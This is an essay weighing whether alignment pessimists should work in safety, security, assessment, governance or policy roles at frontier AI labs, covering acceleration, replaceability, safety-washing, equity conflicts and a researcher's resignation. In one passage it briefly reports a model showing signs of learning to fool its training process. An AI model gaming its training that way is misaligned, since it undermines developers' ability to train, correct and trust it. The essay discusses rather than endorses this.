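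- It can free colleagues for capability work, which means making models more powerful.
- It can help the lab raise money or hire.

80,000 Hours thinks training larger models on more data with more computing power speeds up AI development the most. It expects work done after training, such as building applications, to contribute less directly, though good products attract investment that can pay for faster progress.

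### The alignment technique behind ChatGPT

The standard example of alignment research that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he saw it as a first step, because researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how it fails. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

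In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and a critic argued about how much harm RLHF had done by speeding up AI. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and shortened the time to general AI by 8 to 16 weeks. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would mean RLHF shortened that time by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

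Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI development by one to four weeks. He thought it had this effect because language models were already much better than people realised, and a conversational format made it easy for many more people to try one. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model on good examples of conversations instead of using RLHF. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he "wildly" guessed that all his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI a few days closer.

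The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially useless. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF mattered more than Christiano thought. All the estimates in weeks are guesses too.

If catastrophe is certain, one person whose work brings it forward by even three days takes a total of about 66 million years of life from eight billion people. Christiano thinks the RLHF research was worth it because it helped people make progress on harder alignment problems. He concedes that there would be a "pretty powerful argument" against RLHF if this whole approach to alignment were impractical, because most of the benefits wouldn't be real. He doesn't think the approach is impractical, but many alignment pessimists do.

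Most alignment research has probably had a much smaller effect. Christiano argues that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should account for only a small part of its progress. Even Rogero, who tells people never to join a lab, supports many kinds of alignment work and expects many of them to advance capabilities very little. The danger is that a researcher occasionally finds something that every lab wants to copy, which a security engineer or programme manager is much less likely to do.

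### How the five jobs compare

In the table, entries marked E have some evidence that the effect exists, such as a lab's description of the job or a past event. Entries marked I are inferred from what the job involves. Nobody has measured how many days any of these jobs adds to or removes from AI development.

| Kind of job | Improves models | Makes models fit to sell | Frees colleagues | Helps raise money or hire |
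| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Occasionally a lot (E) | Occasionally a lot (E) | A little (I) | Some (I) |
| Weight security | Hardly at all (I) | Some (I) | Some, but it also slows them down (E) | Some (I) |
| Misuse prevention | Hardly at all (I) | Often a lot (E) | A little (I) | Some (I) |
| Dangerous-capability assessment | Sometimes, depending on the test (I) | Some (E) | A little (I) | Some (I) |
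| Internal governance | Hardly at all (I) | Some (E) | Some (I) | A little (I) |
| Policy | Hardly at all (I) | Some, by keeping rules light (I) | Hardly at all (I) | Some (I) |

Misuse prevention has the clearest link to sales, because safeguards can let a lab release a model it would otherwise hold back. The Anthropic team responsible for safety mechanisms also builds "deployment infrastructure", the systems a company needs to offer a model to customers.

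Assessors can also save a lab money. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that it might discover a model's abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Finding the problem before release prevents harm and avoids that expense.

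CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Hiring more assessors lets a lab release a model sooner if it waits for them to finish. If it would release the model anyway, more assessors make the release safer without making it much earlier.

Security staff can save colleagues time by making it easier to work securely. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, which appears to be a guide for people applying to its security team, describes helping colleagues work securely without having to become security experts. If a new tool saved 1,000 researchers an hour each per week, the lab would gain the equivalent of 25 full-time researchers. Another engineer on the same security team could slow the lab down by adding a slow approval step.

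Money probably matters less than usual at a lab that already has plenty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. One more security hire is unlikely to change what the company can afford this year. It will need far more money later, because it has agreed to buy computing power worth roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count, or $475 billion according to The New Republic. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, so the money would pay for the work a pessimist fears most.

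The effects of these jobs also spread less to other labs than those of research do. Other labs can copy a training method, but a classifier or security system mostly helps the lab that built it. 80,000 Hours points out that companies compete for computing power, staff and investment, so helping one may slow another down. Helping one could also push the other to develop AI faster.

### Is nearly all lab work a way of scaling up?

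Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, argues that labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman AI, and that most of their safety work either helps them continue or gives them an excuse to. For example, some safety researchers plan to have AI supervise other AI, a plan that depends on building systems at least as good as human researchers. Others study how models work inside, which could help someone design more efficient ones. Rogero also expects labs to cut research that doesn't help them build superintelligence.

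A commenter asked whether the advice applied to engineers in general, including those at companies that merely use a lot of AI. Rogero replied that he mainly opposes work that brings superintelligence closer, and that his advice is mostly for people who want to make sure AI goes well. He thinks it is fine to earn a living by providing something ordinary and useful.

This clarification seems to allow for some security jobs. An engineer who keeps criminals from copying a model isn't making the model more capable, and might slow the lab down by restricting access to it. But an engineer who helps researchers work faster under the new restrictions could still fail Rogero's test. Rogero would probably tell both engineers to work elsewhere, since he advises people to avoid organisations that are trying to build general AI, whatever their skills.

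His argument is strongest against people whose work feeds into the next model. It is weaker as an argument against every job at a lab, because an employee's contribution can differ from the company's main output. For example, a lab could spend nearly all its money on scaling and still employ someone whose work slows scaling down.

80,000 Hours, by contrast, thinks roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risk are less likely than most to speed up AI, and that some could slow it down. It also thinks the roles that do speed it up often reduce risk by more than enough to compensate. This is a judgement, and someone who expects alignment to fail can't accept the last part as it stands, because some of that reduction in risk comes from alignment.

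A useful rule of thumb from 80,000 Hours is that it's fairly reasonable to avoid work if a primary effect is to speed up progress towards AI that transforms the world, at least until people know how to build such AI safely. The rule allows exceptions. Under it, someone pessimistic about alignment could accept a job protecting model weights or investigating criminals, but probably not one reducing a classifier's false alarms before a launch.

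### Would somebody else do the job anyway?

80,000 Hours doubts the argument, often made by people who join labs, that they aren't responsible for much acceleration because the lab would otherwise hire someone similar. The lab presumably expects the person it chooses to do better work than the next candidate. High pay and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so another good applicant increases how much work gets done. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

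Christiano gives replaceability much more weight. In his argument about ChatGPT, he called it "a huge correction term", because other people would soon have made a similar product. But he was asking how soon someone else would invent the same thing, while a job applicant is asking who else would fill the vacancy. A lab might have no other candidate as good as the applicant, even if someone else would soon invent what the lab is building.

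The argument applies to a job's benefits as well as its harms. Suppose the next candidate would do 90% as much good and 90% as much harm as you. By taking the job, you add only the other 10% of each. If the harm is greater than the good, taking the job still does net harm, but only a tenth as much as it would if nobody else would fill it.

A pessimist has more reason to take a job that someone else would otherwise fill if that person would make different choices. For instance, a pessimist who tests models might refuse to share the test tasks with the people who train them, while a more ambitious candidate would share them. The lab gets about the same amount of testing either way, but the pessimist does less to make its models more capable. This depends on the pessimist having real discretion and still wanting to use it after a few years at the company.

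Rogero points out another problem with the idea that an ordinary replacement would speed up AI just as much. Someone who relies on it has to hope they aren't much better at the job than the replacement would be.

### How much good does lost time cancel?

One commenter on Rogero's post argued that if labs had even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another replied that doing so could still do harm overall if it left researchers outside the labs with less time.

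Let *L* be the chance that labs solve alignment, and *N* the chance that outsiders do, given enough time. If either success would be enough and the two are independent, the chance that somebody succeeds is

1 − (1 − L)(1 − N)

With *L* = 0.2 and *N* = 0.8, this is 84%. Raising *L* by 0.01 percentage points only matters in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail, so it adds 0.002 points to the total. Lowering *N* by 0.0025 points matters in the 80% of cases where the labs fail, so it subtracts 0.002 points and cancels the gain.

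Suppose that losing a year would lower the outsiders' *N* by two percentage points. Losing about 11 hours would then lower it by 0.0025 points. A lab researcher who raised *L* by 0.01 points but brought superintelligence 12 hours closer would do slightly more harm than good.

The defender of lab work answered that such numbers were easy to construct but unrealistic. An 80% chance does seem high for the outsiders, who may never get enough time without a halt. If *N* were only 0.05, it could fall by about 0.012 before cancelling the same gain in *L*. The calculation also assumes that labs would use a solution that outsiders found.

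A security engineer or a lobbyist adds nothing to *L* that could offset the time lost to any acceleration they cause. The labs' own alignment researchers lose time too, so *L* falls along with *N*. These jobs therefore have to make up for any acceleration by making a halt more likely or preventing harm in the meantime.

These two kinds of benefit differ enormously in size. If a lab with 5,000 employees brings superintelligence a year closer, the average employee accounts for about 1 hour and 45 minutes of that year. A security engineer who speeds up development a tenth as much would account for about ten and a half minutes.

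If catastrophe is otherwise certain, eight billion people who each lose ten and a half minutes lose about 160,000 years of life in total. The engineer would have to save about 32,000 people from an attack five years before the end to make up for this. But if a halt would give everyone another 40 years on average, the engineer would need to raise the probability of a halt by only one in two million.

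The inputs are all invented, but the gap between 32,000 rescues and a one-in-two-million chance is so wide that quite different inputs would lead to the same conclusion. For a pessimist who adds up years of life like this, a job's effect on the chance of a halt usually matters much more than the minutes lost because of it. But that effect could also be negative, and a change of one in two million is far too small for anyone to detect.

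### Why lost time matters less if alignment is impossible

If a job brings superintelligence a year closer, a pessimist expects humanity to lose roughly eight billion years of life, and governments to lose a year in which they might agree to a halt. This is true whether alignment is impossible or just slow to solve.

A pessimist who thinks alignment research is merely slow also has to count the lost research time. If losing a year lowers researchers' chance of success by two percentage points, the expected loss is 160 million lives. At 40 years each, that is another 6.4 billion years of life, which nearly doubles the total loss. If this pessimist also counts the future generations who would have lived after a success, the lost research time matters far more than the year of life everyone loses.

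So someone who thinks alignment is impossible can accept slightly faster AI development in return for preventing an attack. But they should be no less careful about a job that might make a halt less likely, since a halt is their only long-term hope.

A job that speeds up AI by a week now may bring superintelligence closer by less than a week. 80,000 Hours points out that the supply of chips could keep growing while other progress is slow, which could let developers advance faster later. Christiano similarly would rather have developers already spending $10 billion on a training run when they build transformative AI than only $1 billion, because they would have less room to increase spending suddenly.

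Both think gradual progress is safer, partly because researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. A pessimist expects little from that research, but might still prefer gradual progress because it would give governments more time to see what was coming.

### When does protective work take people away from product work?

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

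Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers were away for ten weeks each, product development lost about 29 engineer-years of work.

This is good evidence that security work can displace product work, though the account is Anthropic's own. It is much weaker evidence that the work delayed superintelligence. 80,000 Hours thinks building new features contributes less to superintelligence than training larger models does. The departure of researchers from pretraining may have caused more delay, but Anthropic doesn't say how many left, and it still released Claude Fable 5 in June. Some of the reliability work probably also improved its products for customers.

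Alignment staff sometimes slow the company down too. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its training process. In April, it paused other changes to its main reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while staff repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks, including some that were simply broken. The repairs probably improved later models, so part of the delay went toward faster progress.

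Whether a new employee displaces product work depends on how the lab fills the job. Anthropic's product teams lost engineers when it reassigned them, but those teams can stay the same size when it hires from outside, as it was trying to do for the 32 misuse-prevention vacancies that Axios counted. A new security engineer may also let a borrowed product engineer return to product work sooner. If Anthropic had already employed 150 more security engineers in April, it might not have needed to interrupt product work.

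A pessimist who joins a lab's security team to slow the lab down may help it speed up instead. The person who decides what a team must fix before returning to product work can slow the company, but the people who do the fixing help it speed up again. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says many of its security, safeguards, alignment and policy goals will need large efforts across departments, so there should be more chances to decide what must be fixed. But a new hire is much more likely to do the fixing. Someone who already trains models at a lab can displace capability work more simply by transferring to security and leaving their old job empty for as long as possible.

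## Do these jobs lend a lab credibility it has not earned?

Even a job that slows a lab down can make the lab look safer than it is. Suppose someone well known for worrying about AI joins a lab. Recruits with doubts may decide the company can't be so bad. Officials and customers may believe its assurances more readily, and a colleague who trains models may relax, thinking someone serious is handling the danger. The lab then meets less resistance as it builds superintelligence.

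Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Ellen calls this "safety-washing".

At least one case partly fits the claim about recruits. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon, a pretraining researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he believed Anthropic was more transparent about safety. So Anthropic's reputation on safety, which its safety staff had helped to build, probably attracted a researcher who could make its models more capable. But the reputation did not draw him into the field, because he had already done the same kind of work at OpenAI.

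### The work and the person

An employee's work can reassure people, and so can their presence at the lab. If an assessor publishes a good test showing that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, officials learn something about the model, and the trust this creates is deserved. If the test shows that the model can help, officials should trust the lab less.

The employee's presence is weaker evidence, and people can easily misread it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is responsible, and assumes that worried experts accept 80% of job offers from responsible labs but only 20% from irresponsible ones. If such an expert joins the lab, the official should become 80% confident that it is responsible. But if worried experts actually accept 60% of offers from irresponsible labs, because they hope to reduce the harm from inside, the official should be only 57% confident.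 The official would then be giving the lab 23 percentage points of trust it hasn't earned.

These numbers are invented, but the example explains why a pessimist about alignment should worry more than an enthusiast about lending a lab credibility. A known pessimist's decision to join is surprising, so people may infer a lot from it, while they learn little from an enthusiast's.

Trust can also spread from one subject to another. If a lab has earned its reputation for protecting model weights, an official may assume that it can be trusted with superintelligence too. The official would be wrong, even though the security team had done nothing dishonest.

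### Which of the five jobs reassure people most

This comparison is inferred from what the jobs involve.

| Kind of job | Who notices the employee | What the lab can point to | Likely legitimation cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight security | Mostly colleagues | A claim to have reached some level of protection | Low |
| Misuse prevention | Mostly colleagues | Reports of banned accounts and disrupted attacks | Low to medium |
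| Dangerous-capability assessment | Officials, outside testers, sometimes legislators | Published results and risk ratings | High if the results reassure, negative if they alarm |
| Internal governance | Mostly colleagues and the board | The safety framework and risk reports | Medium to high |
| Policy | Officials and legislators, constantly | The employee's own assurances | High |

A locked server protects the weights whether or not anyone hears about it. But a safety framework is partly a public case for trusting the lab, so whoever drafts it helps make that case. If the lab later drops a promise in the framework, people may continue to trust the lab anyway.

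Anthropic planned to send the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, to a New York City Council hearing on AI on 5 October 2026, while the other labs planned to send policy staff, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One hearing is weak evidence of whom the labs put in front of politicians, but it is consistent with the table.

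Of the people in these jobs, assessors have the most control over whether their work gives a lab credibility it hasn't earned. An assessor who insists on publishing an alarming result reduces unearned trust in the lab, while one who lets the lab publish only the reassuring half of a report increases it, especially if the assessor is well respected.

### The argument over 80,000 Hours' job board

Among people concerned about AI, the argument over whether these jobs legitimise labs has mostly been about a job board. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (July 2024), Raemon accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and of failing to prioritise meaningful work on existential safety. Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing OpenAI's jobs, and personally thought they shouldn't list Anthropic's either, though that case was less clear.

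The manager of the job board replied that 80,000 Hours had also lost confidence in OpenAI. It had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised. But the manager said a listing wasn't an endorsement, and that security staff could do good work even at a reckless company.

The critic who wrote the original post called this a reasonable position on security jobs and disagreed only weakly. The main dispute was about alignment jobs. OpenAI might use the word "alignment" for work that mostly improved its products, and the critic wanted to know what would persuade 80,000 Hours that a safety job was fake. The manager said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or that changed its stated goal to emphasize safety less. He didn't expect the team descriptions to be straightforward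 lies. The critic thought OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for alignment was a good reason to stop trusting its descriptions.

A commenter in a related discussion argued that anyone who works at OpenAI gives some legitimacy to the whole company, including its most dangerous work, even if their own work does no direct harm. Their work therefore has to do enough good to make up for this to be beneficial overall. The argument applies to all five jobs and seems right in principle, but it leaves open how much legitimacy each employee adds. The amount must be far smaller for an unknown security engineer than for a famous critic.

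Another critic argued that if nobody can align superintelligence, all safety research at companies trying to build it is safety-washing, because it gives people a false sense of security. An alignment pessimist may find that conclusion hard to avoid, but it is too hasty even for alignment research, since a researcher who showed that the methods were failing would make people feel less secure. It is a poor argument against security or misuse work, which can stop a thief or a poisoner even if alignment is impossible. Those jobs can still create a false sense of security if people mistake protection from criminals for protection from superintelligence.

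80,000 Hours rejected Ellen's claim that technical safety research at these labs does net harm. At the time, it thought a lab job outside safety could be some readers' best career step. It later said its policy was not to list capability jobs at frontier companies. It also said it wouldn't list a job it considered harmful in the hope that an applicant would do less harm than someone else, or a job that would have a good effect only if people did it badly.

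80,000 Hours recommends almost no jobs at OpenAI, but as a compromise it listed 30 open roles there in safety, policy and security, according to a copy of its OpenAI page from March 2026. It included the policy jobs even though they weren't among those it was confident about. It also suggested that anyone with an offer from OpenAI consider asking 80,000 Hours for career advice.

Critics doubted that warnings would help much. One argued that a disclaimer could make a job look better, because readers would assume 80,000 Hours had a strong reason to list something so dangerous. Another suggested splitting the job board into one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for useful jobs at any organisation. A third wanted blunt warnings written for each organisation.

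One reply to Ellen was that if a worried person turned down the job, someone less skilled and less worried would take it, and the safety-washing would continue a little less effectively. This is a good reply about the work itself, because the lab will publish a safety framework whoever drafts it. The reply is weaker if the lab benefits from employing a well-known pessimist, because an ordinary replacement can't provide that benefit.

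Ellen also objected to treating this as a decision for individuals. One person who stays away tells others very little, but if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would learn that these organisations no longer vouched for the labs.

### How large could the cost be?

Nobody appears to have measured how much a worried employee's presence changes what recruits, officials or customers think of a lab. The nearest evidence is an informal Twitter poll about 80,000 Hours' job board. The board had listed jobs that 80,000 Hours thought would do good alongside jobs meant to build skills and contacts, without distinguishing them. Of about 140 people who voted, 55% hadn't known this and thought it was important. That suggests people misread listings, but the voters chose to take part, and nobody asked them whether a listing made them trust a lab.

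A proper test wouldn't be very hard. Researchers could describe the same lab to several hundred legislative aides, tell half of them that prominent critics of AI had joined its security team, and ask everyone how strictly the government should regulate the lab. They could also give some of the aides the critics' own statements of disagreement.

Until someone does this, a pessimist can only work from guesses. Suppose a lab's 200 best-known worried employees together reassure officials enough to lower the chance of a halt by one percentage point. Each then accounts for 0.005 points on average, or 400,000 lives lost in expectation. An unknown security engineer with a hundredth of that effect would account for 4,000.

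The benefit can be estimated from the earlier survival example, where a ten-point improvement in security saved 36 million lives in expectation, even by the pessimist's estimate. If 200 engineers produced the improvement, each would account for 180,000 lives. The benefit of an unknown engineer's work would be 45 times the harm from lending the lab legitimacy, but a famous engineer would do more harm than good. Different guesses would give a different answer, and the effect on officials could easily be ten times smaller. Still, a pessimist with a public reputation has a reason for caution that mostly doesn't apply to an unknown engineer.

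### Does disagreeing in public remove the cost?

The fullest reply from someone who joined a lab is Joe Carlsmith's account of moving to Anthropic in November 2025. He accepts that people may read too much endorsement into his decision and suspects some of this is inevitable, so he set out where he disagrees with the company. He thinks the technology it is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He doesn't plan to defend the company's conduct, but he doesn't feel bound to speak out whenever he disagrees with it.

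Carlsmith wants people to draw some conclusion from his choice to work at Anthropic, because he is more comfortable there than he would be at some of its competitors. He also thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that judgement. As a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so working for a harmful organisation is likely to be harmful. But a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh this harm. A separate moral question is whether it is acceptable to take part in a harmful organisation even when the results are good. Here he relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, including companies he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

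The first step is convincing, and a security engineer at a reckless lab illustrates it well. The intuition is less convincing to an outsider, because most people would find it hard to conclude that their friends were doing something wrong. A pessimist also can't use all of Carlsmith's reasons, because Carlsmith thinks people should invest in making AI systems safe as well as in restraining their development, and a pessimist expects the safety work to fail.

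In the example of the official, a statement like Carlsmith's corrects the mistaken assumption. Its readers learn that someone may join a lab he thinks could help cause human extinction, so they should infer less from his working there. But a busy official may not read the statement, and may hear only that another critic has gone to work at Anthropic.

Candour can also improve a lab's image. Evan Hubinger, one of the people Carlsmith had in mind, leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, treated him as being honest about a trap in which no lab thinks it can stop alone. Readers could come away more frightened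 of AI and more impressed with Anthropic for employing someone who says such things.

One commenter on Carlsmith's account wanted the company's policy team and leaders to say whether they agreed with statements like his, and to tell policymakers if they did. That would do more than an employee's disclaimer, because the lab itself would give up some of its unearned credibility.

Security staff could copy only part of what Carlsmith did. They can't publish the weaknesses they know about, because thieves could use them. So the public may hear that a lab has hired excellent security people but not that those people think its defences are poor. Carlsmith also had readers before he joined, and he spent a good deal of time agreeing with Anthropic on what he could write. A junior engineer is unlikely to have his audience or bargaining power.

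But an engineer can say that superintelligence should be illegal without revealing any secrets. Several lab employees have done so by signing the public call for a prohibition. A little-known engineer may correct most of the false impression by signing it and being honest with friends who are considering a lab job.

### Shares and silence

Many lab employees receive shares or rights to shares in the company, so they stand to lose a lot of money if the lab stops building more powerful models. Below Carlsmith's account, a critic asked why he was comfortable with this when his job might require him to judge whether further training was safe.

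Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real, and strongest for employees who influence how the company trades safety against profit. He still planned to accept the equity for the time being, giving weight to what he could donate and to his own freedom, security and family. He added that a cash salary can bias people too, since an employee may not want to risk it by making trouble.

Another Anthropic employee said equity had almost no effect on their decisions, and that they had perhaps never thought about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee accepted that an outsider could reasonably suspect this, but thought friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider were much stronger sources of bias. If so, giving up equity would remove a bias that outsiders can easily see,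 but it wouldn't make an employee impartial.

A third participant pointed out that equity affects an employee's credibility differently inside and outside the company. Colleagues may listen to someone who argues for a costly pause because that person would lose money along with them. The public can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, and many people assume talk of extinction is marketing, so a speaker with no shares is easier to believe.

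The conflict matters most for assessors and governance staff, because outsiders rely on their judgement that a model is safe enough. It matters less for security engineers who block intrusions, though they may also hesitate to propose a restriction that would delay a profitable launch. Carlsmith considered one remedy, which is to pay safety staff the same total amount entirely in cash. Paying them less would push people who care about money towards capability jobs.

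OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements also gave the company unearned credibility by keeping former employees from criticising it. Critics in the job-board dispute say that OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' equity, and one thinks this alone should have disqualified it as an employer. While the agreements were in force and secret, an applicant who heard no complaints from former staff might have concluded that there was little to complain about. One critic described a friend who left OpenAI convinced they had done good alignment work, but a few months later was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed. This is a second-hand story about one person, but a former employee in that position might have had to keep the change of mind private.

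### When an insider leaves

Working at a lab also gives a person credibility, which they can use against the lab. On 8 September 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Almost nobody had heard of Coxon before he quit Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as a 27-year-old with barely any online presence who wasn't a major figure even among people who worry about AI. Within days of his resignation, the heads of rival labs agreed that development should slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports more than 100 million views and credits Coxon with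 bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto one bill.

The number of views measures attention, and the claim about the senators is the outlet's own. The attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter had already alarmed people, and Hindustan Times compares the resignation to a match on a growing pile of worrying developments. Coxon acknowledged that his leaving wouldn't slow the race on its own, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Still, the same words from an unknown mathematician outside the labs probably wouldn't have reached so many people.

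Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but he left because he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Mint reports that he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered a safety role before deciding that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he had already moved to safety work by then, so it isn't clear whether he had tried it before deciding this. It adds that he left two months before his equity vested, which made it harder to accuse him of speaking for profit.

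Some supporters of faster AI development say Coxon's exit was part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he made the decision alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He also says he is not a whistleblower, because he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private. A security engineer could do the same without revealing any weaknesses in the lab's defences.

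But Coxon didn't have any of the five jobs. One reply to Ellen had predicted that people would dismiss a warning of disaster more easily from a safety specialist than from an ordinary AI engineer. Reporter.gr mentions a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger. That warning set off nothing comparable, although it came before the summer's attacks. If the prediction is right, the jobs that do most to speed up AI also give people the best platform for warning about it, but a pessimist can't sensibly spend years training models to get that platform.

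At the New York hearing in October, Coxon called the companies "extremely reckless" but asked for fairly little. He thought some kind of slowdown at the frontier might be necessary, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026).

If a pessimist took a job at a lab planning to resign loudly later, the lab would benefit from their presence until then. The resignation might come when few people are paying attention, and each further resignation is likely to be less newsworthy than the last. If the plan became public, the people who called Coxon's exit a plot would have a much better example of one.
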